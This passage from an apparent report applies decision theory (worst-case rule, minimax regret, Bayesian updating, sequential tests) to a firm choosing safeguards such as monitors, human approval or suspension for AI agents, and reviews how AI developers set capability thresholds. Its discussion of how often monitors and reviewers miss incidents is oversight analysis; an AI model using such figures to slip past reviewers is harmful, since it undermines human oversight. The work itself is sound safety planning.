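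With a 95% upper limit on the rate, the worst-case figure for the chosen option would be too low in at most 5% of first years, which makes it more trustworthy for budgeting. The choice itself may be no better, because a firm can forecast its costs cautiously and still buy too much protection. Bayesian inference also corrects the optimism if the prior is right.

### The Bayesian objections

Al-Najjar and Weinstein test the worst-case rule against a standard of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after hearing an analysis of it. They argue that people who follow the rule fail this test when they make decisions over time.

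Suppose a person names black or red and wins $10 if the ball is yellow or the colour they named. Before the draw, the worst-case rule favours red, with worst-case expected winnings of $6.67 compared with $3.33 for black. Now suppose that someone will announce whether the ball is yellow before the person names a colour. If it is not yellow, the probability of black lies between one third and one, and that of red between zero and two thirds. Black now has the better worst case, so the person abandons the plan to name red.

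Someone who foresees this would rather not hear the announcement, and would pay up to $3.33 to avoid it. Someone who does not foresee it can lose money for certain. For example, they might pay a small fee to name the colour later, intending to say red, and then say black, which they could have bet on without the fee.

Sticking to the original plan causes another problem. Suppose the $10 prize for yellow is an optional extra that costs $3. A worst-case chooser buys it and plans to name red, but would have planned to name black without it. Once the person learns that the ball is not yellow, the only remaining effect of buying the extra is that $3 has been spent, yet the planned colour still depends on whether the person bought it. Some theorists avoid this conflict by discarding distributions that would make the person abandon the plan, here every urn with fewer than 20 red balls. Al-Najjar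 and Weinstein reply that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

The firm has a milder version of the information problem. Suppose an audit could reveal its true baseline rate and both safeguard factors. The worst finding would lead the firm to suspend the feature at $4.0 million a year, which is also its worst-case cost without the audit. The audit is therefore worth nothing under the worst-case rule, even though it would save $3.9 million a year if the agents were nearly harmless. Under minimax regret, the firm would pay up to $1.95 million for it.

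A further objection is that one implausible distribution can determine which safeguard the firm chooses. A manager who thinks that either the best estimates or the worst combination is right would have to give the worst combination a probability above 62% to prefer suspension to human approval on average cost. The choice also depends on the confidence level. With both safeguard factors at the top of their ranges, the firm suspends the feature if it uses a 95% limit on the baseline rate, but chooses human approval if it uses an 80% limit. The choice changes at about 82%, and the rule provides no basis for setting the level above or below that point.

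### How defenders of ambiguity replied

Several replies appeared in a 2009 special issue of the journal Economics and Philosophy. Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued that when the evidence doesn't support any particular prior, admitting this can be more rational than picking one anyway. On their view, rationality requires beliefs to be justified as well as consistent.

Nehring accepts much of the criticism but thinks the argument can be reversed. If caution about unknown probabilities is rational, then awkward choices over time may be a real drawback of not knowing the probabilities, which people may have to accept. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable in the first place.

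For a firm that reviews its safeguards once a year, the urn reversals are probably a minor worry. Another year of incident data will usually narrow the firm's range of probabilities, whereas in the urn, learning that the ball is not yellow turns a known two-thirds chance of winning with red into a chance anywhere between zero and two thirds. The dependence on an extreme distribution is more serious because it affects the firm's first choice of safeguards.

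### The case for minimax regret

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude minimax regret from their critique. Manski favours this rule because regret measures how much a decision-maker loses by not knowing the truth.

Manski also shows that regret takes account of both the chance of a mistake and its size. Suppose the true rate is three incidents a year, so human approval is best, and the firm again treats its first-year count as the rate. It has a 5.0% chance of buying nothing, which costs $3.3 million more than human approval, a 14.9% chance of buying the monitor, which costs $0.8 million more, and a 3.4% chance of suspending the feature, which costs $1.3 million more. Its expected regret is

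0.050 × 3.3 + 0.149 × 0.8 + 0.034 × 1.3 = $0.33 million a year

Manski contrasts this with conventional hypothesis tests in medicine. These tests usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better and a 10% to 20% chance of failing to adopt one that is better, regardless of how much each error would harm patients. A firm that kept its current safeguards until a new one passed such a test would make the same mistake of ignoring how much harm each error would do.

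The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a vendor offers the firm an untested tool that costs $1.0 million a year and might stop every incident or none.

| Option | Maximum regret without the tool on offer ($ million) | Maximum regret with it on offer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A: nothing more | 7.04 | 8.49 |
| B: automated monitor | 5.64 | 7.09 |
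| C: human approval | 1.95 | 4.30 |
| D: suspend the feature | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Untested tool | – | 8.04 |

The firm would not buy the tool, which has one of the highest maximum regrets. But if the tool worked perfectly, the firm would have high regret for choosing human approval, and that possibility makes it switch to suspension. It switches even though it has learned nothing from the vendor's offer about its agents, its reviewers or the cost of suspension. Under the worst-case rule, the offer would not change the firm's choice.

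Nehring defends this kind of dependence with a version of Pascal's wager. A secular life scores −10 if a god exists and 0 otherwise. A religious life scores +9 if the person picks the right god, −11 if they pick the wrong one, and −1 if there is none. A single faith may look attractive on its own, but with more than 20 equally credible faiths, picking one at random does worse on average than a secular life, whether or not a god exists. Nehring concludes that whether an option is a robust choice depends on the list it is chosen from.

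The argument is persuasive when the extra options are as well supported as the original one, because picking the original was then arbitrary. The untested tool is different, since the firm knows almost nothing about it. A firm that uses minimax regret should list only options for which it has some evidence and check whether dropping any of them changes its choice.

### When aversion to ambiguity reduces prevention

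In 2013 David Alary, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich derived conditions under which people who dislike ambiguity spend less on prevention than people who are neutral toward it, although it seems natural that they would spend more.

Economists call prevention "self-protection" and damage limitation "self-insurance". *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) cites a 1985 result that greater risk aversion affects self-insurance more reliably than it affects self-protection. Alary and his co-authors found a sharper contrast for ambiguity aversion, which under their conditions raises demand for self-insurance and lowers demand for self-protection.

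An ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to the scenarios in which a loss is most likely. This lowers the value they place on a safeguard that reduces the chance of loss by less in those scenarios than in others. If the person is also risk-averse, ambiguity aversion can lower demand even for a safeguard that reduces the chance of loss equally in every scenario, because paying for it hurts more when a large loss is likely to follow.

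A safeguard meets this condition when it might fail in the cases where the operator needs it most. A safeguard that reliably stops a fixed fraction of incidents does not meet it. Such a safeguard prevents more incidents when the baseline rate is high, so aversion to ambiguity makes it more attractive.

Suppose the firm can choose only between the monitor and doing nothing. Under the worst-case rule, the monitor's value is the amount by which it lowers the worst-case cost:

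$2 million × 4.74 × (1 − highest plausible safeguard factor)

| Highest plausible factor | Value of the monitor ($ million a year) | Does the firm pay $0.5 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.74 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | No |
| 1.0 | 0 | No |

At the best estimates, the monitor prevents $1.0 million of losses a year. Aversion to ambiguity therefore raises the monitor's value if the highest plausible factor is below about 0.89 and lowers it if that factor is higher. If the factor may be as high as 1.0, the worst-case cost is $9.99 million with the monitor and $9.49 million without it. The firm then declines the monitor, even though it would save a net $0.5 million a year at the best estimates.

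Under minimax regret, the firm would buy the monitor. Buying it has a maximum regret of $0.5 million, the price wasted if the monitor turns out to be useless. Doing nothing has a maximum regret of $6.1 million, because the monitor might have stopped 70% of a large number of incidents.

The same problem applies to damage limitation. The rollback system that halves the cost of each incident has a worst-case cost of $5.24 million if it is sure to work. If it might fail every time, its worst case is also $9.99 million, and the firm would decline it. The choice depends on whether the firm can rule out failure. A modest test that lowered the monitor's highest plausible factor to 0.9 would be enough for the firm to accept the monitor.

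### How the rules perform on small samples

No published experiment appears to compare these rules on a choice between safeguards. The closest evidence comes from simulations and exact calculations for simpler problems.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning agent that applies the worst-case rule. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, updates them as it observes results, and picks the action with the best worst-case expected reward. In tests on a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown rewards, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. This is a proof of concept, and comparing agents by worst-case regret favours one that uses a worst-case rule. A bandit agent also learns from every action, while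 the firm may wait a year to see one incident.

*Learning Against Nature* gives exact results for very small samples, but it covers forming beliefs rather than choosing safeguards. A person starts with two equally likely possibilities and sees one signal pointing to the first. The signal is right somewhere between 50% and 100% of the time. The minimax-regret belief in the first possibility is 75%. If regret is the squared difference between the person's belief and that of someone who knows the signal's accuracy, the maximum regret is 1/16, compared with 1/4 for ignoring the signal or trusting it completely. Under the worst-case rule, the person would ignore the signal, since it might be pure noise. But with large samples, a person using minimax regret learns much more slowly than someone who knows the accuracy.

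The rules can be compared exactly for the firm's problem if the safeguard factors stay at their best estimates and each incident costs $2 million. The firm sees one year of incidents and then chooses an option. Under the first rule, it treats the count as the true rate. Under minimax regret, it uses the exact 90% interval for the rate, and under the worst-case rule, it uses the exact 95% upper limit.

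| Incidents in the first year | Count as the rate | Minimax regret | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing more | Monitor | Human approval |
| 1 | Monitor | Human approval | Human approval |
| 2 to 5 | Human approval | Human approval | Suspension |
| 6 | Human approval | Suspension | Suspension |
| 7 or more | Suspension | Suspension | Suspension |

Minimizing Bayesian expected loss with a flat prior leads to the same choices as minimax regret at every incident count. The average annual cost of following each rule is the average of the annual costs of its possible choices, weighted by the probability of each choice.

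| True baseline rate | Cheapest option if the rate were known ($ million) | Count as the rate ($ million) | Minimax regret or flat prior ($ million) | Worst-case rule ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 3.03 | 2.85 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.98 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.23 | 4.14 | 4.00 |

The worst-case rule is cheapest only when the true rate is above about six incidents a year. At eight a year it saves $0.14 million compared with minimax regret, but at one a year it costs $0.70 million more. Much of that extra cost comes from using the conventional 95% upper limit, because two incidents raise the limit to 6.30, just past the point where suspension becomes cheapest. With a 90% limit, the rule's average cost at a true rate of one a year would fall from $2.45 million to $2.07 million.

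These figures are averages, so they favour rules that aim at average cost. They also leave out uncertainty about the safeguards and about the size of a loss. But they weaken the statistical argument for the worst-case rule, because in this problem the rule removes the optimism from the firm's forecasts but usually makes its decisions more expensive.

### Matching the rule to the problem

A firm that can recover from its losses will make this choice many times, so it can sensibly minimise its average loss over the years. Expected loss or minimax regret suits it better than the worst-case rule. If one bad year would close the firm, or if its agents could do irreversible harm, later good years cannot make up for the loss, and the worst-case rule is easier to defend. That rule still averages over outcomes under each distribution, so the firm should combine it with a limit on the chance of a ruinous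 year.

The worst-case rule also needs a defensible ceiling on losses, because a guessed ceiling can determine which safeguard is chosen. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since it compares losses in the same extreme cases. An operator that can only guess the ceiling may do better to limit the probability of a catastrophe, which does not require estimating how bad the catastrophe could be.

Bayesian expected loss is the best choice when the operator can defend its prior to someone who doubts it. Pooled records from many similar firms, including their exposure, would be a good basis for that prior. A single incident is not enough, because the flat and Jeffreys priors then lead to different options.

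Who bears the harm affects both the loss figure and the choice of rule. Suppose each incident costs clients a further $2 million that the firm never pays. Under the best estimates, including that harm raises the annual cost of the monitor to $2.5 million and of human approval to $2.3 million, so human approval becomes cheaper even without allowing for ambiguity. Manski leaves it to society to decide what a public planner should count as welfare, whereas a private firm has an incentive to leave out what others pay. Minimax regret also treats a dollar of lost business as equal to a dollar of harm. That is reasonable when the firm bears both, but harder to justify to clients who never agreed to the risk.

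The firm in the example can absorb a $2 million loss, has assumed a fixed cost per incident and has no prior it could defend to a sceptic. Minimax regret fits those facts best, so the firm should pay for human approval. For any task in which an agent could irreversibly harm a client, the firm should apply the worst-case rule and suspend the feature unless it can show that its reviewers catch enough of the dangerous actions.

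## Revising the choice as new evidence arrives

The firm pays for human approval, has no incidents in its second year and must decide whether to keep paying. The second year's data are harder to use than the first year's because the firm gathered them with a safeguard in place.

### A clean year under human approval

If the firm counted the second year in full, it would have one incident in two units of exposure, and the upper limit on its baseline rate would fall from 4.74 to 2.37 incidents a year. But reviewers may have stopped incidents that would otherwise have happened. A year under a safeguard counts only as a fraction of a year, and that fraction is the safeguard factor. If reviewers let through just 10% of incidents, the clean year is worth a tenth of a year without them:

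upper limit = 4.74 ÷ (1 + 0.1) = 4.31 incidents a year

The worst-case cost of human approval falls faster than this limit suggests. If the factor is 0.1, the baseline rate could be as high as 4.31, but few incidents would get through. If the factor is 0.4, more would get through, but the clean year then counts as 0.4 of a year and the baseline rate can be at most 3.39. After n clean years, the worst case is still a factor of 0.4:

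worst-case cost = 1.5 + 2 × 0.4 × 4.74 ÷ (1 + 0.4n)

This formula assumes that reviewers will let through the same share of incidents next year as they did in the past. If that share can change from year to year, reviewers who have been excellent so far (0.1) could be poor next year (0.4).

| Clean years under human approval | Upper limit on the baseline rate | Worst-case cost if the factor is constant ($ million) | Worst-case cost if the factor can change ($ million) |
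|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.74 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| 1 | 4.31 | 4.21 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 3.61 | 4.66 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 3.22 | 4.42 |
| 6 | 2.97 | 2.62 | 3.87 |

Human approval first beats suspension, at $4.0 million, after two years without an incident if the factor is constant and after six if it can change. Reviewers tend to become less careful with practice, so the firm should repeat its planted-case test every year before relying on the two-year figure.

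The firm can learn more by auditing the actions its reviewers rejected. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar approach, in which analysts reconstruct what would have happened if a car's safety monitor had not intervened. If the audit showed that none of the rejected actions would have caused an incident, the second year would count in full. The upper limit would then be 2.37, and the worst-case cost of human approval would be $3.40 million after only one clean year.

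Moving to a cheaper safeguard takes much longer. Under minimax regret, the firm would need 17 years of human approval without an incident before it switched to the monitor, because each of those years might count as only a tenth of a year. If it knew that each year counted as exactly 0.2 of a year, seven years would be enough.

### How suspension can become permanent

If the firm had followed the worst-case rule, it would have suspended the feature in the second year. A suspended feature has no exposure, so a year without incidents would provide no evidence about the baseline rate. The upper limit would stay at 4.74 and the worst-case cost of human approval at $5.3 million. Under the rule, the firm would therefore keep the feature suspended every year, even if the agents were nearly harmless.

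*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the same circular problem for cars. Only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is also the reason not to deploy it. The paper proposes basing the decision on expected safety, supported by validation, sound engineering, feedback after deployment and a good safety culture.

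Shrinking the ambiguity set as evidence arrives does not ensure that the agent keeps gathering informative evidence. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) use a Wasserstein ball whose radius is proportional to the entropy of the agent's beliefs, a measure of how undecided the agent is. They prove that the agent's expected reward approaches the best achievable with full knowledge, but only if the agent keeps trying actions whose results can distinguish between the possible environments.

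Their worked example shows why that condition matters. An agent can sprint across a bridge for a penalty of 1 or crawl for a penalty of 20. Reaching the other side earns 100, and falling carries a penalty of 1,000. Crawling always succeeds, while sprinting succeeds only if the environment is benign. The agent sprints once it is 98.3% sure the environment is benign, but crawling gives it no information, so it can become surer only if evidence comes from elsewhere. The ambiguity set doesn't change this threshold, because the same radius applies to both actions and cancels out. An agent that maximized expected reward would also switch at 98.3%.

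### Paying for a trial

The firm can avoid permanent suspension by running the feature with human approval on part of its work and suspending it for the rest. If the factor is constant, human approval becomes cheaper than suspension in the worst case after about 1.3 units of clean exposure. The firm would reach that point in 2.6 years with half of its work in the trial, or in 5.2 years with a quarter. At the start, the trial's worst-case cost exceeds that of full suspension by $0.65 million a year with half the work and $0.33 million a year with a quarter.

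These annual figures overstate the price of learning, because the firm can stop when something goes wrong. Suppose it runs the whole feature with human approval and suspends it permanently after the first incident. Let r be the number of incidents a year that get past the reviewers. Each year of running saves $2.5 million compared with suspension, and the average running time is the chance of an incident during the planning period divided by r. The trial's expected extra cost over the whole period, in millions of dollars, is therefore

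(2 − 2.5 ÷ r) × chance of an incident during the period

In the worst case, r is 1.90 and the trial adds $0.68 million in total, however long the period. At the best estimate, r is 0.2 and the trial saves $9.1 million over ten years. The worst-case rule still rejects the trial because it adds cost in the worst case. A firm that otherwise follows the rule can treat the $0.68 million as the price of information and decide whether to pay it.

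Running the trial on a smaller share of the work barely reduces this maximum over a long period, because the first incident happens later but still costs $2 million. Using a smaller share helps more when one fault could harm many clients at once, or when the firm might not notice the first incident until several more had happened.

### Confidence bootstrapping

An operator that expands a trial in stages needs to know how large each stage can be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give a formula for systems that have had no accidents. In the process they call confidence bootstrapping, some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and safe operation then raises that confidence, which justifies more operation.

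The assessor begins with a probability that the system has no dangerous faults. After a period without accidents, the assessor calculates the confidence horizon, which is the largest amount of further operation that has, say, a 95% chance of being free of accidents. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, so the result holds for every prior with that starting probability. The horizon is a fixed multiple of the amount of past operation.

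| Starting confidence that the system has no dangerous faults | Confidence horizon for a 95% chance of no accident, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

With 92% starting confidence, one year without incidents in a fixed fleet of vehicles supports five more years of operation. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, it reaches the same amount of operation sooner, so the evidence supports further operation for only about 1.45 times the period since production began.

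A sudden expansion can sharply shorten the horizon. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which supports 600 more vehicle-months of operation, or ten years with those five vehicles. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon at or above 15.4 months.

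An operator's confidence before a trial matters more than the clean record when predicting far ahead. For a period 100 times as long as past operation, the operator needs almost as much confidence before the trial as after it. For complex systems, which nobody can claim are completely free of faults, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from confidence that the failure probability is below some very small figure. This works only for short horizons, and the operator has to keep adding evidence from simulation and verification.

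A single accident disproves the assumption that the system has no faults and removes all the confidence based on it. The firm therefore cannot use this method for its current agents, which have already caused an incident. The method might work for a much more restricted agent, such as one that can change only a copy of a client's data, if engineers could verify the restriction separately.

*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) argues that bootstrapping by miles and phased deployment will not work as their supporters hope, and that testing without a human driver is unsafe. The objection is strongest when the people at risk have not agreed to the trial. Bootstrapping limits the chance of an accident during each stage, but it cannot make an early stage safe if the starting confidence was wrong. A firm that keeps its reviewers in place during the trial and can restore clients' data can run a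 trial more safely than one that tests an unsupervised car on public roads.

### Two ways to update a set of distributions

The firm recalculates its range from the whole record each year. Decision theorists describe two more general ways to revise a set of priors. One is to update every prior with Bayes' rule and keep them all. The other is to discard the priors that fit the record poorly and update only the rest.

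Prior-by-prior updating can leave the set of priors unchanged. Suppose the firm's set contains one prior for each rate from 0.05 to 4.74, and each prior assigns probability 1 to its own rate. Evidence cannot change a probability of 1, so the set stays the same after any number of clean years. If each prior instead spreads its probability over many rates, updating does change the priors, and their predictions move closer together as data accumulate.

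New evidence can even widen the set of probabilities. Suppose a firm knows that a new agent has a 50% chance of a serious fault. It runs a test that is equally accurate for faulty and sound agents, but knows only that this accuracy is between 10% and 90%. If the test reports a fault, the probability of a fault equals the chance that the test is right. If it reports no fault, the probability equals the chance that the test is wrong. Either result turns a known 50% into a range of 10% to 90%. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, call this dilation. It is one source of the objection that people who follow the worst-case rule may pay to avoid information.

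A year under a safeguard is also an ambiguous signal, but a more useful one. The two experts put the baseline rate at 0.4 and 3.4 incidents a year, with a 20% chance that the higher figure is right. After a year of human approval with no incidents, that chance falls to between 7% and 16%, depending on how many incidents the reviewers let through. After a year with exactly one incident, it rises to between 39% and 61%. The firm can tell whether to raise or lower the probability, but it now has a range instead of a single figure.

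Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, model both effects. In their account, a theory combines a prior with an explanation of how each observation came about. For the firm, a theory would include a baseline rate and a safeguard factor for every past year. The decision-maker keeps a theory if

likelihood of the record under the theory ≥ α × likelihood under the best theory

The threshold α lies between 0 and 1. Almost every theory passes the test when α is near 0, and only the best-fitting ones pass when it is 1. Each test uses the whole record, so a theory discarded earlier can pass later.

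With an α of 0.05, the firm's first-year data are consistent with rates from about 0.02 to 5.7 incidents a year. A second year with no safeguards and no incidents would lower the upper end to about 2.9. Six incidents in the third year would then raise it to about 5.2.

Epstein and Schneider also separate what a person can learn from what keeps changing. In one thought experiment, someone draws from a series of urns that each hold five balls. One ball has the same colour in every urn, and a different administrator chooses the other four each time. After enough draws, the person can learn the fixed ball's colour, but the other balls in the next urn remain as uncertain as ever. Similarly, if the firm's clients or reviewers change in ways it does not understand, the firm's range will stop narrowing at some point. This is why there is a separate column for a changing safeguard factor.

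Discarding theories too readily can make an unfamiliar option look better than a familiar one. Heyen (2014) shows that under Epstein and Schneider's rule, a person who dislikes ambiguity can prefer a bet on an urn of unknown composition to the same bet on a known one. The firm could make a similar mistake if it set α at 1. It would then estimate a rate of zero for a new agent after one week without incidents, and that agent would look safer than a familiar one with a known rate of one incident in ten years.

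An operator with few incidents should therefore use a low threshold. The 0.05 threshold used above matches the exact 95% upper limit when no incidents have been recorded.

### What resets the record

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. AI agents change so often that an operator following this rule might never have more than a few months of evidence.

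The alternative is to carry over part of the old record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the chance of failure in summer is at most 1 in 1,000.

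After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, worst-case confidence in that claim is 84.4% with no winter data and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 more summer ones would. More winter driving would add little, because it cannot remove the remaining doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

The 90% figure is a judgment that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support by noting that adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, but those percentages do not determine how confident the assessor should be. Their analysis also keeps the car's software fixed and leaves updates to future work, so an operator should not apply their ratio to a new model.

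Changes in users can matter as much as changes in software. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, treat risk as depending on both an AI system and its surroundings, so the same system can pose different risks to different groups of users. After a change in either users or software, the firm would need to check its baseline record and its safeguard tests separately.

| Change | Baseline record | Safeguard factor |
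|---|---|---|
| New model version | Start a new block, and carry over old exposure only with evidence that the new version is no worse | Repeat the planted cases, because the new model may make different mistakes |
| New tools or permissions | Start a new block for the tasks that use them | Plant examples of the newly possible actions |
| New users or clients | Keep a separate block until their tasks prove similar | Repeat the test if their tasks look different to reviewers |
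| New reviewers or monitor settings | Keep the old record, but mark the date | Repeat the test |

Discarding old incidents requires more caution than discarding old exposure. If the firm is unsure how far the first year applies to a new model, it can keep that year's incident in the count but include only part of the year's exposure. If it counts a quarter of the first year, and the new model then runs for a year without safeguards or incidents, the upper limit would be 4.74 ÷ 1.25, or 3.8 incidents a year.

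### When one incident predicts another

All these updates treat incidents as independent. Yan and colleagues instead let errors cluster in their model of coding logs, and they also tested this idea on 950 runs in which agents carried out tasks with competing goals. As with the coding logs, including past failures improved predictions of later ones, though the gain was small.

A simple version changes what the firm should do just after an incident. Suppose its agents have an underlying rate of 0.5 incidents a year, and each incident triggers half an incident more on average, with an effect that fades over about a month. The long-run average is still one incident a year, but the rate right after an incident is

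0.5 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.5 incidents a year

At the best-estimate safeguard factors, suspension is cheapest at that rate. After about a day, the rate falls below 6.25 and human approval becomes cheapest. After about 50 days, it falls below 1.7 and the monitor becomes cheapest. The firm would therefore tighten its safeguards immediately and relax them gradually.

Yan and colleagues trained a controller in a simulation to choose how urgently to move a project between human direction and autonomous AI, and how much effort people spend on checking. When past incidents had half their standard effect on the rate of new ones, people were in charge 0.9% of the time in runs that began under AI control. That share rose to 46.4% with the standard effect and 73.6% with 1.5 times that effect. The fixed cost of human control mattered just as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the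 human share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

The controller scored better than leaving either people or the AI in charge throughout. But the simulation assumes that checking weakens the link between one incident and the next, and that the controller detects every incident immediately. A firm that discovers damage months later would tighten its safeguards after the dangerous period had ended.

### Rules that allow repeated checks

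A firm that checks its incident record continuously will eventually see a misleading result. An ordinary 95% upper limit on the incident rate has a 5% chance of being too low on a date fixed in advance. The chance of error is higher if the firm relaxes its safeguards the first time the limit drops below a target. The limit can drop below the target after a long enough period with no incidents, a longer one with one incident, and so on. If the true rate is exactly at the target, the chance of wrongly relaxing safeguards at one of the first four such points is about 11%, and it grows with further checks.

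Statisticians call a rule "anytime-valid" if its error guarantee holds however often someone looks at the data. Banerjee and Raju describe one such method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines a few human-checked labels with many machine-generated ones to detect when risk has risen. It suits systems that produce a steady stream of labelled outputs. For rare incidents, the firm can use the likelihood ratio from Abraham Wald's sequential test of the 1940s. To decide whether to tighten, it compares a high rate with a low one:

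evidence = (high ÷ low)^(number of incidents) × e^(−(high − low) × exposure)

Each incident raises the ratio of the evidence for the high rate to the evidence for the low rate, and each month without an incident lowers it. If the true rate is at or below the low rate, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the firm checks every day. The firm uses the inverse of this ratio to decide whether to relax its safeguards.

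For human approval, the firm might compare its best estimate of 0.2 incidents a year getting past reviewers with the worst case of 1.90. One incident multiplies the evidence for the worst case by 9.5, which is below the threshold of 20. Two incidents within about ten and a half months of the start would take the evidence past that threshold, and the firm would suspend the feature.

To relax the safeguard after a trial, the firm would compare a rate of 0.2 with 1.25, the rate at which human approval and suspension cost the same. Once the evidence reaches 20, the firm could restore the feature for all its clients, with reviewers still in place. That takes 2.9 units of exposure without an incident, and each incident adds 1.7 units. The earlier figure of 1.3 units was lower because it used the first-year record and applied to a single check.

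If the firm prefers to tolerate no incidents during the trial, it can relax after 2.4 units (3.0 ÷ 1.25) without an incident. It may check this rule as often as it likes, but it must not restart the count after an incident, because an unsafe agent would then eventually have a long enough run without incidents by luck.

The tightening test has the opposite weakness, because a long clean record makes it slow to react if the agents become more dangerous. After five clean years, it would take six incidents in quick succession to reach the threshold. The firm should therefore start a new tightening test every year and after every change of model. Ten yearly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 100 would reduce that to about 10%, but the firm would then suspend the feature only after three incidents in a year.

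These guarantees depend on incidents being independent and on the firm fixing the rates before it sees the data. If incidents cluster, false alarms will be more common than calculated. The firm can also act before it has statistical proof. At the best estimates, pausing the feature for a month after an incident costs about $0.18 million more than continuing with human approval, and it gives staff time to find out whether the same fault could recur.

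## How AI developers, regulators and insurers choose safeguards now

The firm in the example compares what its safeguards cost across a range of incident rates. The companies that build the most capable AI models instead set thresholds for what a model can do, and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. Tests often cannot show whether a model has reached a threshold, and the choice of safeguards then depends largely on how the company handles that uncertainty.

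### Acting on a danger that tests cannot rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They are meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but its policy requires them unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold for needing them. Anthropic had started work on the protections earlier. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model did not need ASL-3, but the company saw a growing risk that later ones would.

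OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, with levels called "High" and "Critical". In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI made both decisions as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

The next decision concerned GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By September 1 it had firmer evidence, because the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra two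 days later, with its most advanced cyber capabilities restricted.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | What the company adopted | Stated cost | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, May 2025 | Anthropic could not yet place the model safely below the threshold | Filters on dangerous answers, a bug bounty and more than 100 security controls | Moderate extra computing and some blocked legitimate queries | Threshold, with doubt counted as crossing |
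| High in biology, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of crossing | Stronger safeguards, wider testing and more security | No figure in OpenAI's 2026 posts | The same |
| High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | No definitive evidence of crossing | The safeguards that the High level requires | No figure in OpenAI's 2026 posts | The same |
| Astra, August 2026 | Early tests left Critical capability possible | Stricter isolation, monitoring of all agentic use and a pause on work that did not comply | Delays to development | The same |
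| Astra, September 2026 | Tests showed that Astra met the threshold | Stronger refusals, monitoring and restricted access | Delayed release, significant computing costs and interruptions to legitimate work | Threshold for the safeguards, judgment for the release |

The first four decisions contain one step of worst-case reasoning. An ordinary threshold rule would compare the best estimate of a model's capability with the threshold. These companies apply the safeguards unless

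highest plausible capability < threshold − margin

Unlike DRO, the threshold rule does not take the price of safeguards into account. Suppose the firm had to use human approval unless its upper limit on the baseline rate was below 1.7 incidents a year. Its upper limit is 4.74, so it would have to buy human approval. With the safeguard factors at their best estimates, the worst-case rule leads to the same choice. But if the price of human approval rose from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, its worst-case cost would be $4.4 million, and the firm would suspend the feature under the worst-case rule, while the threshold rule would still require human approval.

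A threshold rule has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how much damage it would do. For a weapons attack, either estimate could be little more than a guess. But all the weighing of costs and benefits happens when the threshold is set, and outsiders rarely see that reasoning. The rule also requires the same safeguards whether the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is 2% or 60%.

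The decision to release Astra follows neither rule. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which resembles satisficing but without a numerical target. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) similarly argues that the ASL-3 safeguards meet the company's own standard.

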